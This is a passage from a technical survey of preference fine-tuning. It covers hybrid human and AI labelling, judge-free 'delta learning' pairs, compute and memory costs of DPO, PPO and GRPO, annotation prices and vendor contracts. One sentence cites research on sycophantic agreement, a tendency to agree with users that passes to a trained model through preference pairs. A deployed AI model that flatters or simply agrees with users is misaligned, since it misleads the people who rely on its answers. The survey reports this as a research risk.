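2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. The software subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, and the scheme keeps it. A large negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern, and the scheme reverses it without asking anyone. People label the doubtful pairs, beginning next to the ones it reverses. If the safe region starts at +3, for example, a label with a gap of +4 stays, one with −4 changes sides, and one with −2 is likely to go to a person.
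4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look reliable. The cycle then repeats.

To reduce the number of human labels needed, Xu and colleagues ran the cycle on a random quarter of the data, then used the last reward model to label the whole set. This required human labels for about 9,700 comparisons in HH-RLHF (6%) and about 6,500 in a summarisation dataset (7%). At $1.30 each, the human labels for HH-RLHF would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for labelling the full dataset. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers against those of the SFT model.

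| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| The full scheme, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows use the same number of human labels but differ in more than the choice of pairs. The scheme also repeats the human labels, leaves out doubtful AI labels during training and relabels the whole set with the last reward model. When Xu and colleagues removed the repetition and filtering, five rounds of selected human labels raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when they used both. Unlike the mixtures of Banerjee and colleagues, this scheme keeps one set of prompts and responses and only corrects the labels.

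No annotators took part, however. The "human" labels came from the public datasets, but Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summarisation data. The correct answer was therefore always one that a reward model could learn, which probably makes the scheme look better than it would with real people. The scheme's reward models matched about 90% of held-out labels, while those that Lee and colleagues trained on unaltered human labels from similar data matched 72 to 79%. Real annotators would also receive the hardest pairs, and may take longer over them and disagree more often.

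*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses a predictor to decide which comparisons people should label and which a model should label. The predictor learns from comparisons that have both human and AI labels, and estimates how good a reward model a given mixture of the two would produce. The method then looks for the assignment with the highest estimate. A team would need comparisons with both kinds of label to train the predictor, so the team's saving depends on finding a public dataset that resembles its own data.

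### Pairs that need no judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use no judge. The larger of two models writes the chosen response and the smaller writes the rejected one. They hypothesize that a pair can improve a model if one response is clearly better than the other, even if the model could already write something as good as either.

They tested this first on formatting. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81, because the model learned the direction of the difference and used far more headings than either example. The result also shows how badly an unwanted difference between chosen and rejected answers could distort a model.

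Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Let θ* be the correct weights, scaled to length 1, and let θ_c and θ_r be the weights of the better and the worse teacher. Each teacher's α is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct ones, so a higher α means a more accurate teacher. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions, and

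$$\left\langle \theta^*,\ \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert} \right\rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

The right side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, so the difference points partly towards the correct weights even if both teachers are poor. Teachers with α of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60% and 53% of the time, but they can still improve a student that is right 70% of the time. The proof requires that the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's too strongly, which is rarely a problem when there are many dimensions.

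The hypothesis also held for a full training recipe. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data but used Qwen 2.5 3B for the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the rejected ones. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks after SFT, 63.4 after further training on these pairs, and 63.0 after further training on the original data instead. The GPT-4o labels for the original data cost about $10,000. When GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, it chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

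Results improved as the average quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with those from the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than SFT alone. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was then making the model less likely to produce responses much better than its own.

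For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers adopted the size rule partly because too few open models produced the visible reasoning they needed to give a judge a choice of responses. They used 200,000 prompts, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). More SFT on the Qwen 3 32B responses made the model worse, but DPO with those responses as chosen and Qwen 3 0.6B's as rejected raised many of its scores. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a coding score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 and a competition maths score from 57.6 to 62.7, while an instruction-following score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. For the version without visible reasoning, the developers combined size-rule pairs with pairs judged by a language model, and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

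Newer evidence is less favourable. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models also differ in style. If the larger one uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that looks only at bullet points identifies the chosen response with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert 0.8 - 0.3\rvert = 75\%$$

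The trained model can learn the same shortcut, and more pairs from the same two models only reinforce it. Curci and colleagues tested this on a dataset of responses written by several models and judged by a language model. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, the score fell by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs. Using responses from more than two models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

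This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data on two models. The two groups used different prompts, generators and trained models, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. A team that wants to label by model size should probably use several pairs of generators and compare the result with a small judged set before relying on it.

### Reasons to keep people

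The most common argument for human labels is that a general-purpose AI judge won't label well in a new or specialised domain. The experiments that compared human and AI labels didn't test this, because they used everyday conversation and Reddit summaries, on which such a judge is likely to do well. Xu and colleagues argue that the pairs that are hard for a judge matter most when a company adapts a model to its own task, and that sometimes only the company's specialists may see the data, but their tests cover neither situation.

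AI labels have also not been tested against expert judgement. Labels that match a crowdworker's on summaries may not match a doctor's on drug interactions. The closest evidence is from Skywork-Reward-V2, where results improved when annotators followed a strict protocol and used search tools, but that experiment did not compare the annotators with an AI judge that had the same tools.

Experiments have partly tested for errors that the judge and the trained model share. Lambert notes that the software that labels comparisons can also evaluate the finished model, so a bias can pass through both stages undetected. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using human evaluators, and the AI labels still performed well. Xu and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues used different models for labelling and evaluation, which helps less if models from different companies have the same bias, such as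 favouring a confident tone.

Some faults may also be invisible to a reviewer who reads the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns a tendency to agree with the user that passes to the trained model through preference pairs on neutral material.

Licences and contracts can also determine whether a team uses human or AI labels, whatever the experiments find. Banerjee and colleagues plan to release their synthetic data for non-commercial use only, because the collection of personas it is based on has that restriction. A commercial provider's terms may also limit the use of its model's outputs for training other models. A team should check the terms for both the generator and the judge before it starts. Hiring annotators avoids restrictions on AI-generated labels, but restrictions may still apply to the responses if someone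 else's model wrote them.

A team can test which of its comparisons need human labels by having two annotators and the AI judge label the same 400 pairs. At $1.30 per label, the human labels would cost $1,040. If the judge agrees with each annotator about as often as the annotators agree with each other, human labels on similar pairs would probably add little. With 400 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but this rises to about 6 for a type of prompt with only 50 pairs. If the judge seems to do worse on one type of prompt, the team should label more pairs of that type before deciding to have people label all of them.

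## Compute cost, calculated and measured

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute that preference fine-tuning needs. The estimate is useful for ratios, such as how much more compute a comparison takes than an SFT example, but it is a poor predictor of the bill because real runs use a small and varying share of the hardware's capacity. Training records give actual GPU-hours, and some also include the trial runs and evaluations that a formula leaves out.

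### Operations per example

Let N be the number of model parameters and T the number of tokens in a response. For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass over the response takes about 2NT operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, takes about twice as many. SFT needs both passes, or about 6NT operations in total. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor, uses the same rule to compare the pretraining costs of models.

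For one DPO comparison, the model in training runs both passes on two responses, and the reference model runs only the forward pass on each:

$$2 \times 6NT + 2 \times 2NT = 16NT$$

Storing the reference log-probabilities reduces this to 12NT, but the team still has to compute them once, so a single pass over the data takes 16NT either way. Storing them saves compute only if they are reused. Over 15 trial runs on the same comparisons, it lowers the total per comparison from 240NT to 184NT, or by 23%.

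For 100,000 comparisons, a model of 8 billion parameters and responses of 500 tokens, DPO takes 16 × 8 billion × 500 × 100,000 operations, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in most of the records below, can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. No training run reaches that peak, but *Olmo 3* reports 41 to 43% of it in pretraining. At 40%, the DPO run would take 4.5 H100-hours, and SFT on the chosen responses alone would take 1.7.

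These figures leave out the prompts, which the model has to process along with each response. A 500-token prompt would double both figures. The rule also omits the part of the attention calculation that grows with the square of the text's length, which matters little at 500 tokens but more at 10,000.

### Memory

Memory determines how many GPUs a team needs, even for a short run. In a common setup for training all the weights, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two running averages. A model that only runs forward needs 2 bytes per parameter.

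LoRA avoids most of this. Applying LoRA at rank 16, a common size, to every matrix in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds about 42 million weights. At 16 bytes each, these take up 0.7 GB, and the frozen model takes up another 16 GB.

| Training an 8-billion-parameter model | Memory |
|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | 128 GB |
| DPO, all weights, reference model loaded | 144 GB |
| DPO, all weights, reference values stored | 128 GB |
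| DPO with LoRA | 17 GB |
| PPO, all weights, four networks of the same size | 288 GB |

An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so DPO with LoRA fits on one, while DPO on all the weights needs at least two and PPO at least four. In practice the numbers are higher, because training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Activations grow with the amount of text, and DPO usually processes two responses together. PPO also needs memory for the program that generates text.

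A team that runs short of memory can use gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, adding about 2NT operations per response. LoRA saves about 2NT operations per response, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. For DPO, this reduces the operations only from 16NT to 12NT, while LoRA cuts the memory to about an eighth.

### PPO and text generation

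PPO does more work on each response than DPO. If all four networks have the same size and the software uses each answer for one update, the count per answer is

- 2NT to generate the answer
- 6NT for the forward passes of the reward, reference and value models
- 12NT to update the main model and the value model.

The total is 20NT, compared with 8NT for each response in a DPO comparison. PPO software often makes several passes over a batch before discarding the responses, and with four passes the total is 56NT. The team must also train the reward model first, which takes another 12NT per comparison.

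A smaller reward model reduces the number of operations. With *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released one 8-billion-parameter reward model for language models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Scoring an answer from the largest language model takes 2% as many operations as a forward pass of that model.

Generation accounts for a tenth of the 20NT, but it can take most of the running time. The model produces one token at a time, and for each one the GPU reads every weight from memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model that means reading 16 GB, which takes an H100 about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.02 milliseconds, so the processor is idle nearly all the time. If the GPU generates many answers at once, it can read the weights once to produce the next token of every answer.

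For 100,000 answers of 500 tokens, everything except generation takes about 5 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Generation takes about 8 hours if the GPU generates 8 answers at a time, or 1 hour if it generates 64. The 1-hour figure is optimistic because a batch isn't finished until its longest answer is. If one answer in every batch of 64 runs to 2,000 tokens, generation takes about 4 hours. Long answers also fill the memory with cached results, which limits how many answers the GPU can generate at once.

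Generation therefore takes most of the time when answers are long, uneven in length or spread thinly over many GPUs. Models that write out their reasoning usually produce long answers of uneven length. Better software recovers some of the lost time. According to *Olmo 3*, changes to the algorithm and infrastructure made that project's reinforcement learning four times as fast.

### The ratio of DPO to SFT in practice

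In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to compare two texts and find statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. Each training method started from the same ready-made chat model and used LoRA for three passes over the data. They estimate that a run took 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100.

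SFT and DPO drew on the same 16,916 training examples, but the DPO set left out any example for which the researchers couldn't make a valid rejected response. DPO therefore took at least 2.96 times as long per example. The researchers used LoRA and gradient checkpointing, with which the operation count is 6NT for SFT and 16NT for DPO, a ratio of 2.67. The calculated ratio is close to the measured one because slow software and long prompts affect both methods in much the same way.

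The hours are less useful for planning because one set of times covers models that differ more than tenfold in size, and because the prompts contain two whole articles or reviews.

A DPO stage can still use less compute than the SFT stage before it, because it usually has far fewer examples. For the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, each SFT run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The DPO runs used 64 GPUs each, and the whole set took about 18 hours, so a single run needed at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, an eighth as much.

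### What a DPO run takes

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) has the most detailed records. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues ran DPO on Qwen 3 models of five sizes, training all the weights for one pass over 258,622 comparisons from Olmo 3's public data. They repeated part of the experiment with 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The averages below are their GPU-hours divided by the number of runs, scaled to 100,000 comparisons. The calculated column assumes 500 tokens per response, no prompts and 40% of peak speed.

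| Model size | Calculated H100-hours | Measured, Olmo 3 data | Measured, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 billion | 2.2 | 38 | 13 |
| 8 billion | 4.5 | 41 | 31 |
| 14 billion | 7.9 | 64 | 31 |

The 8-billion-parameter model took seven to nine times as long as the formula predicts. Text length probably explains some of the difference. If each prompt and response together averaged 1,000 tokens, the calculated time would double to 9 hours, and the runs on Olmo 3's data would have used about 9% of the hardware's peak speed. The software cut any text longer than 4,096 tokens, and even if every text had been that long, the runs would have used only 36% of peak speed.

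How the software used the GPUs seems to matter more. Each GPU handled one comparison at a time, which is too little work to keep it busy, especially with a small model. With Olmo 3's data, Mahadik and colleagues also split the three largest models across eight GPUs, which had to exchange weights throughout training.

Splitting a model across GPUs can make training much slower. The 4-billion-parameter model took 38 hours with Olmo 3's data, when the researchers split it, and 13 hours with UltraFeedback, when each GPU held a whole copy. Differences between the datasets probably explain little of this gap, since the smallest model took about the same time on both. The researchers may have split the model to make room for long texts, because it and a reference model need 72 GB of an 80 GB card. Whole copies may have fit with UltraFeedback because its texts were limited to 2,048 tokens. A team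 with the same memory problem should try storing the reference values or using LoRA before splitting the model.

At $2 per H100-hour, the price used in *Olmo 3*, DPO on 100,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model costs $9 by the formula and $63 to $81 by these records. Wang and colleagues estimate $0.0003 per comparison, or $30 for 100,000, based on the running times of their own experiments, which used LoRA and cheaper L40S GPUs. For a team planning its first run, ten times the formula's result would be a better estimate than the result itself, and a test on 1,000 of the team's own comparisons would be better still.

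### What online reinforcement learning takes

Recent reports of reinforcement learning at a comparable scale use GRPO, which has no value model. Hossain and Karmaker report that a GRPO run on their task took about 80 hours on two to four H100s. That is 160 to 320 GPU-hours, or 5 to 10 times as many as DPO.

GRPO took longer than DPO mostly because it generated eight answers to each prompt, while DPO used two stored responses. Per response, GRPO took only 1.2 to 2.5 times as long. GRPO with an automatic reward needs about 10NT operations per answer, 1.25 times DPO's 8NT. The measured ratios start near this calculated ratio and go higher, as expected given that generation is slow.

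The extra computing did not improve results on this task. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 out of 100 at finding agreement after SFT, 55.6 after GRPO and 46.3 after DPO. The task has a known correct answer, which suits SFT, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where people can only compare answers.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports longer runs with GRPO, tested on competition mathematics. On eight H100s, a run took about two days (384 GPU-hours) for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and five days (960 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter run used nine times the GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues needed for DPO on 258,622 comparisons with a model of the same size.

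PPO with a reward model would probably take longer than any of these runs, because it does twice as many operations per answer as GRPO with an automatic reward, according to the counts above. Generating the text would still take the same time.

Reinforcement learning also has no fixed end, since training can continue for as long as the model's scores improve. *Olmo 3* reports about five days of final reinforcement-learning runs before the release of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The developers then continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce version 3.1. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the paper's assumed price, roughly a hundred times the cost of one of its DPO runs.

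### Searching for settings

A team rarely gets good results from its first run. Mahadik and colleagues trained each model with many combinations of learning rate and β, then ranked the results by Elo rating. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO with the best settings scored 176 points above SFT, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. DPO with the worst settings scored about 295 points below the best, making the model worse than SFT alone.

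Copying somebody else's settings is an unreliable way to avoid the search. The settings that worked best on Olmo 3's data gave the worst result of the nine combinations tried on UltraFeedback for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes either, as the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one.

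The Tülu 2 team succeeded with Zephyr's settings, but success only required that the model improve, and nobody reported how much better other settings would have been. The Olmo 3 developers worked out their recipe on models of up to 7 billion parameters and applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, but they still searched for a new learning rate at each stage.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues tried 15 combinations on Olmo 3's data. Training took 1,578 GPU-hours and evaluation another 500. The total is about 20 times the GPU-hours of one training run and would cost about $4,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Across all their models, the study used 8,454 GPU-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation, excluding SFT and all jobs that crashed or that the researchers cancelled.

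Stopping weak runs early saves much of this compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the largest. A team could start all 15 runs, stop at 30%, evaluate them and finish only the best three, which is safer than finishing only one when the correlation is 0.76. That would take the equivalent of 6.6 full runs, or about 690 GPU-hours for training instead of 1,578.

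Software that uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one can also help. In simulations based on the recorded runs, such methods did better than random choice when the budget allowed about 16 full runs. With a budget of two full runs, they did no better because they had too few results to learn from.

### Evaluation and lost days

Mahadik and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's loss on held-out comparisons and the quality of its answers. That loss takes minutes to compute, so the search would need much less compute if a team could use it to pick the winner. On a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst, the combinations with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst of all.

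Generating and judging answers instead took 29% of the total computing in the same study. The researchers evaluated 11 checkpoints from each run on 11 benchmarks, four of which used two judge models. This comes to about 3 GPU-hours per checkpoint for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, evaluation on Olmo 3's data took longer than training because the judge models were the same size regardless of the size of the model being evaluated.

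Evaluation still takes a lot of compute with automatic scoring if the answers or the test set are long. Hossain and Karmaker used no judge model, but testing a model on all four parts of their task took 36 to 44 hours on one H100, about as long as the four SFT runs combined. In the SFT stage of *Olmo 3*, about 12 hours of evaluating, merging and checking models followed 36 hours of training.

Hardware faults also raise the cost. The Olmo 3 developers' 18-hour DPO search stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. They also lost at least a day of the final reinforcement-learning runs to stability problems. A team that pays for 64 GPUs while they sit idle for a day loses about $3,100, more than the $2,300 cost of one of those DPO runs. Teams that rent by the hour can release the machines, but may then have to wait to get them back.

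### Labels against compute

Wang and colleagues leave computing out of their budgets because, they argue, labels are the main cost of fine-tuning. They put training at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example, depending on the method and model size, and a human label at $0.50 to $1.00, which is at least 1,600 times as much. An AI label, at $0.001, costs only about three times as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model on one example with DPO. They acknowledge that their cost model leaves out the search for settings.

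The table uses the records above to include the cost of the search, which consists of 15 full runs with one evaluation each. It assumes an 8-billion-parameter model, $2 per H100-hour and the label prices from Wang and colleagues. The DPO estimate uses the slower of the two rates from Mahadik and colleagues, and the reinforcement learning estimate uses the 960 GPU-hours from *Cost-Aware Learning*.

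| Project | Labels | One run | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 4,000 human comparisons | $2,000–4,000 | $3 | $140 |
| DPO, 100,000 human comparisons | $50,000–100,000 | $81 | $1,300 |
| DPO, 100,000 AI comparisons | $100 | $81 | $1,300 |
| Online reinforcement learning, 4,000 human comparisons | $2,000–4,000 | $1,900 | $29,000 |

With human labels and DPO, the labels cost far more than the computing, even after a thorough search. Training on a comparison once costs about $0.0008, so at 50 cents per label, a team would have to make more than 600 runs before the computing cost as much as the labels.

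With AI labels, the price per label determines when computing starts to cost more than the labels. At $0.001 per label, this happens at the second run. At the $0.0102 that Banerjee and colleagues paid for each helpfulness comparison, it happens at the 13th run.

Labeling with AI can take about as much compute as training, because the labels also come from running a model. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reads two 500-token responses performs 2 × 32 billion × 1,000 operations, or 64 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same comparison with DPO takes 16 × 8 billion × 500 operations, which is also 64 trillion.

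Online reinforcement learning also reverses the result for human labels. One run costs about as much as 4,000 cheap comparisons, and a 15-run search costs many times more. Few teams would search that widely at this price, but even three runs would cost more than the labels. This estimate is rougher than the others because the 960 GPU-hours come from long mathematical answers and include no reward model. Short chat answers would take less time to generate.

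These sums exclude salaries and assume that the team pays only for the hours it uses. On those assumptions, a team that pays people for comparisons and trains with DPO has little reason to economise on trial runs. At 50 cents a label, the whole search for the 4,000-comparison project costs as much as 280 labels, and it guards against settings that would leave the model worse than SFT alone.

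## Prices, contracts and reliability of human annotation

The computing estimates assumed that a human label costs 50 cents to $1. Published prices for one comparison run from 10 cents to $20. Much of this 200-fold range comes from differences in the work, such as text length, the annotators' qualifications and the number of people who judge each pair.

### Published prices

The lowest cost figures are for annotators who worked directly with the researchers. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues estimate that a comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work, including some of the paper's authors, who were unpaid. They checked pairs from public datasets, so nobody had to produce new prompts or responses. They prioritized pairs with a clear answer and discarded those they couldn't decide. A team that wants labels on its own model's responses, including the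 difficult ones, will probably pay more.

Banerjee and colleagues derived a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation from a 2022 Anthropic crowdwork bill. This is a lower bound because the bill is a minimum figure. It covers only payments to workers, so a buyer would also have to pay staff to write instructions and check the results. If a conversation contained several comparisons, each cost less. Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents is about half the per-conversation cost.

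Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* gives the highest price, $5 to $20 per comparison. Lambert has bought data from commercial vendors, so this is probably what a vendor charges, including management and profit. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the range, but another estimate in the same post allows a rough check. He puts the whole cost of post-training Llama 2, including staff, at $10 million to $20 million, with 1.4 million comparisons. At $5 each, the comparisons would have cost $7 million, which is within that total. At $20 each, they would have cost $28 million, which exceeds it. Either Meta paid close to the bottom of the range or one of the estimates is wrong.

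Most annotation contracts are private, so outsiders can't settle questions about price and pay. NVIDIA bought the labels for its HelpSteer3 dataset from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and published the data without the price. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the vendors' statements about pay. Scale AI says its pay is fair and competitive and depends on the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living. Translated promises at least the local minimum wage. Both companies benefit from appearing to treat workers well, and neither statement includes an amount that a buyer could check.

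### What the price depends on

A wage becomes a price per comparison once the team knows how long a judgement takes, how many it needs and how many comparisons it will keep:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{hourly wage} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per comparison}}{\text{share of comparisons kept}}$$

The table starts from a cheap label, and each row adds one change to those before it. The amounts are illustrative except the $12 an hour, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) paid 106 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants.

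| Work | Cost per usable comparison |
|---|---|
| $12 an hour, 2 minutes, one judgement | $0.40 |
| Longer texts that take 10 minutes | $2.00 |
| Three judgements of each pair | $6.00 |
| A quarter of the comparisons discarded | $8.00 |
| Specialists at $40 an hour | $26.67 |

These changes alone cover more than the gap between the Skywork and Interconnects prices, even before a vendor's margin.

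Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to calculate prices. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges that work with very long videos, used three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge each of 152 pairs of answers. The workers spent 87 hours in total and earned an average of $8.23 an hour, which comes to $716, or about $1.57 per judgement and $4.71 per pair. These figures cover only wages, so a buyer would have to add any platform fees.

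In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), requiring a written rationale raises the wage cost of judging a pair of programs from about €0.44 to €2.50. In the qualification task, people judged eight pairs in 15 minutes at €14 an hour. When annotators also had to give a rationale, the researchers planned for only six pairs an hour, at €15 an hour. This estimate assumes that people keep up the qualification speed during the main task, which they may not.

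Reading time sets a minimum on how long a careful comparison takes. The average comparison in HelpSteer3 has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each. That is about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The coding comparisons are a quarter longer. Annotators also wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice and could search the internet to check claims.

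Expert labels usually cost more, but experts don't have to live in expensive countries. HelpSteer3 required its coding annotators to have work experience in software engineering. Americans made up 25% of them, compared with 57% of the annotators for general questions. Another 20% of the coding annotators were in India and 15% in Egypt. If pay follows local living costs, as Scale AI says, a coding label could cost less than you would expect from its difficulty.

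### Annotation speed

Skywork's annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That is 78,000 to 117,000 comparisons over 39 weeks, which at the stated prices cost between $7,800 and $82,000.

Liu and colleagues also say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and that roughly 100,000 human labels are enough to train a strong reward model. The weekly rate is consistent with both statements, but 500,000 is a very loose upper limit, because annotators would have needed to complete almost 13,000 pairs a week to get near it in nine months.

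Even if every pair took the full five minutes, 3,000 pairs a week would take only 250 hours, the work of about six full-time people. The annotators must therefore have worked part-time or spent many hours on other tasks, such as correcting the notes attached to each pair. A team that plans from the time per judgement alone will underestimate how long its project takes.

Language models also helped with the fastest judgements by checking many responses for correctness in advance, so the annotators didn't have to. People can read about 40 words in ten seconds, so the quickest decisions must have involved short texts or skimming.

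Liu and colleagues give an example of two ways to spend a $50,000 budget. A team could buy 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each, or it could buy 50,000 human labels, 500,000 labels from guided language models at 5 cents each, and several million automatically checked pairs at 1 cent each. The second plan exceeds the budget, because the human and AI labels alone use all $50,000. It would fit with 300,000 AI labels and one million checked pairs.

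### Buying from a vendor

Vendors can recruit and manage thousands of annotators, but they are harder to deal with than a crowdwork platform. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes a purchase from the buyer's side. The 2026 version of Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* repeats most of this account.

The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators, and they favour large budgets and well-known brands. A new company may therefore wait a long time for data, or have to use a newer vendor. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract a customer.

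Buyers should read the contract carefully because default terms often prohibit them from publishing the data, sometimes in the fine print. This restriction is negotiable, since NVIDIA released the HelpSteer datasets under a licence that allows commercial use. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others listed companies they had never worked with as customers, so a buyer should contact a vendor's references directly.

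Next, the buyer and the vendor agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of special cases. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the annotators' first ratings showed that the instructions left questions open, such as whether a response's coherence should depend on earlier turns in the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was ambiguous. NVIDIA and its vendor had to settle these questions during the project.

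Teams have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead. A team that falls behind can't simply postpone delivery, because the vendor has already assigned those annotators to other customers for the following weeks.

The data then arrive in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and much of that data is discarded. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

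A contract for human preference comparisons costs about $500,000. Lambert calls this typical in his lecture but describes it as a smaller contract in his chapter. At $5 to $20 per comparison, it buys 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons. If the buyer must discard two of six equal batches, 17,000 to 67,000 remain, and the price of a usable comparison rises to between $7.50 and $30. A discount on the first batches saves less than it seems, because those batches are the most likely to be discarded.

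### Hugging Face's six-week purchase

Lambert was at Hugging Face when it first bought human comparisons. Annotators compared responses from the models the company was training, and the vendor delivered the results over six weeks. The purchase brought no meaningful gain on the team's evaluations. Interconnects attributes this to the team's lack of preparation for RLHF rather than to the labels.

The deliveries continued anyway, and in the last weeks annotators were comparing responses from models the team had little confidence in. The account doesn't give the price, the number of comparisons or any scores, so we can't tell how much money was lost or whether better labels would have helped.

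On-policy data make this kind of failure more likely, because the team has to train, test and serve a new checkpoint every week. If it misses a week, the next batch covers responses from an outdated model. Example answers for SFT don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the current model's output.

Lambert now says that a team needs a robust post-training recipe before it buys even simple preference data. A team can rehearse the whole cycle with a public dataset such as HelpSteer3, paying only for computing and staff time. A team that can't train and test a model on a new batch within a week isn't ready for a contract with weekly deliveries.

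### How often annotators agree

Agreement rates in published work vary widely.

| Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT | Varied prompts | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's annotators, 2022 | Helpful conversation | 63% |
| Two researchers, 50 pairs | Helpful conversation | 80% |
| Two researchers, 50 pairs | Summaries | 60% |
| Skywork, new labels against the original ones | Objective questions | 81% |
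| Skywork, new labels against the original ones | Subjective questions | 76% |

The Anthropic rate and the two researchers' rates come from Banerjee and colleagues. The researchers' rates are rough because they cover so few pairs. Liu and colleagues obtained the Skywork rates by having people relabel verified pairs without help from language models. Since the original annotators had discarded pairs they couldn't judge, these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary data.

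Many papers report Cohen's κ instead of a percentage. It measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If annotators choose between two responses and pick each equally often, p_e is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6 and 63% gives 0.26. If annotators use a scale, researchers often weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. A weighted κ therefore can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

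### Repeated labels and filtering

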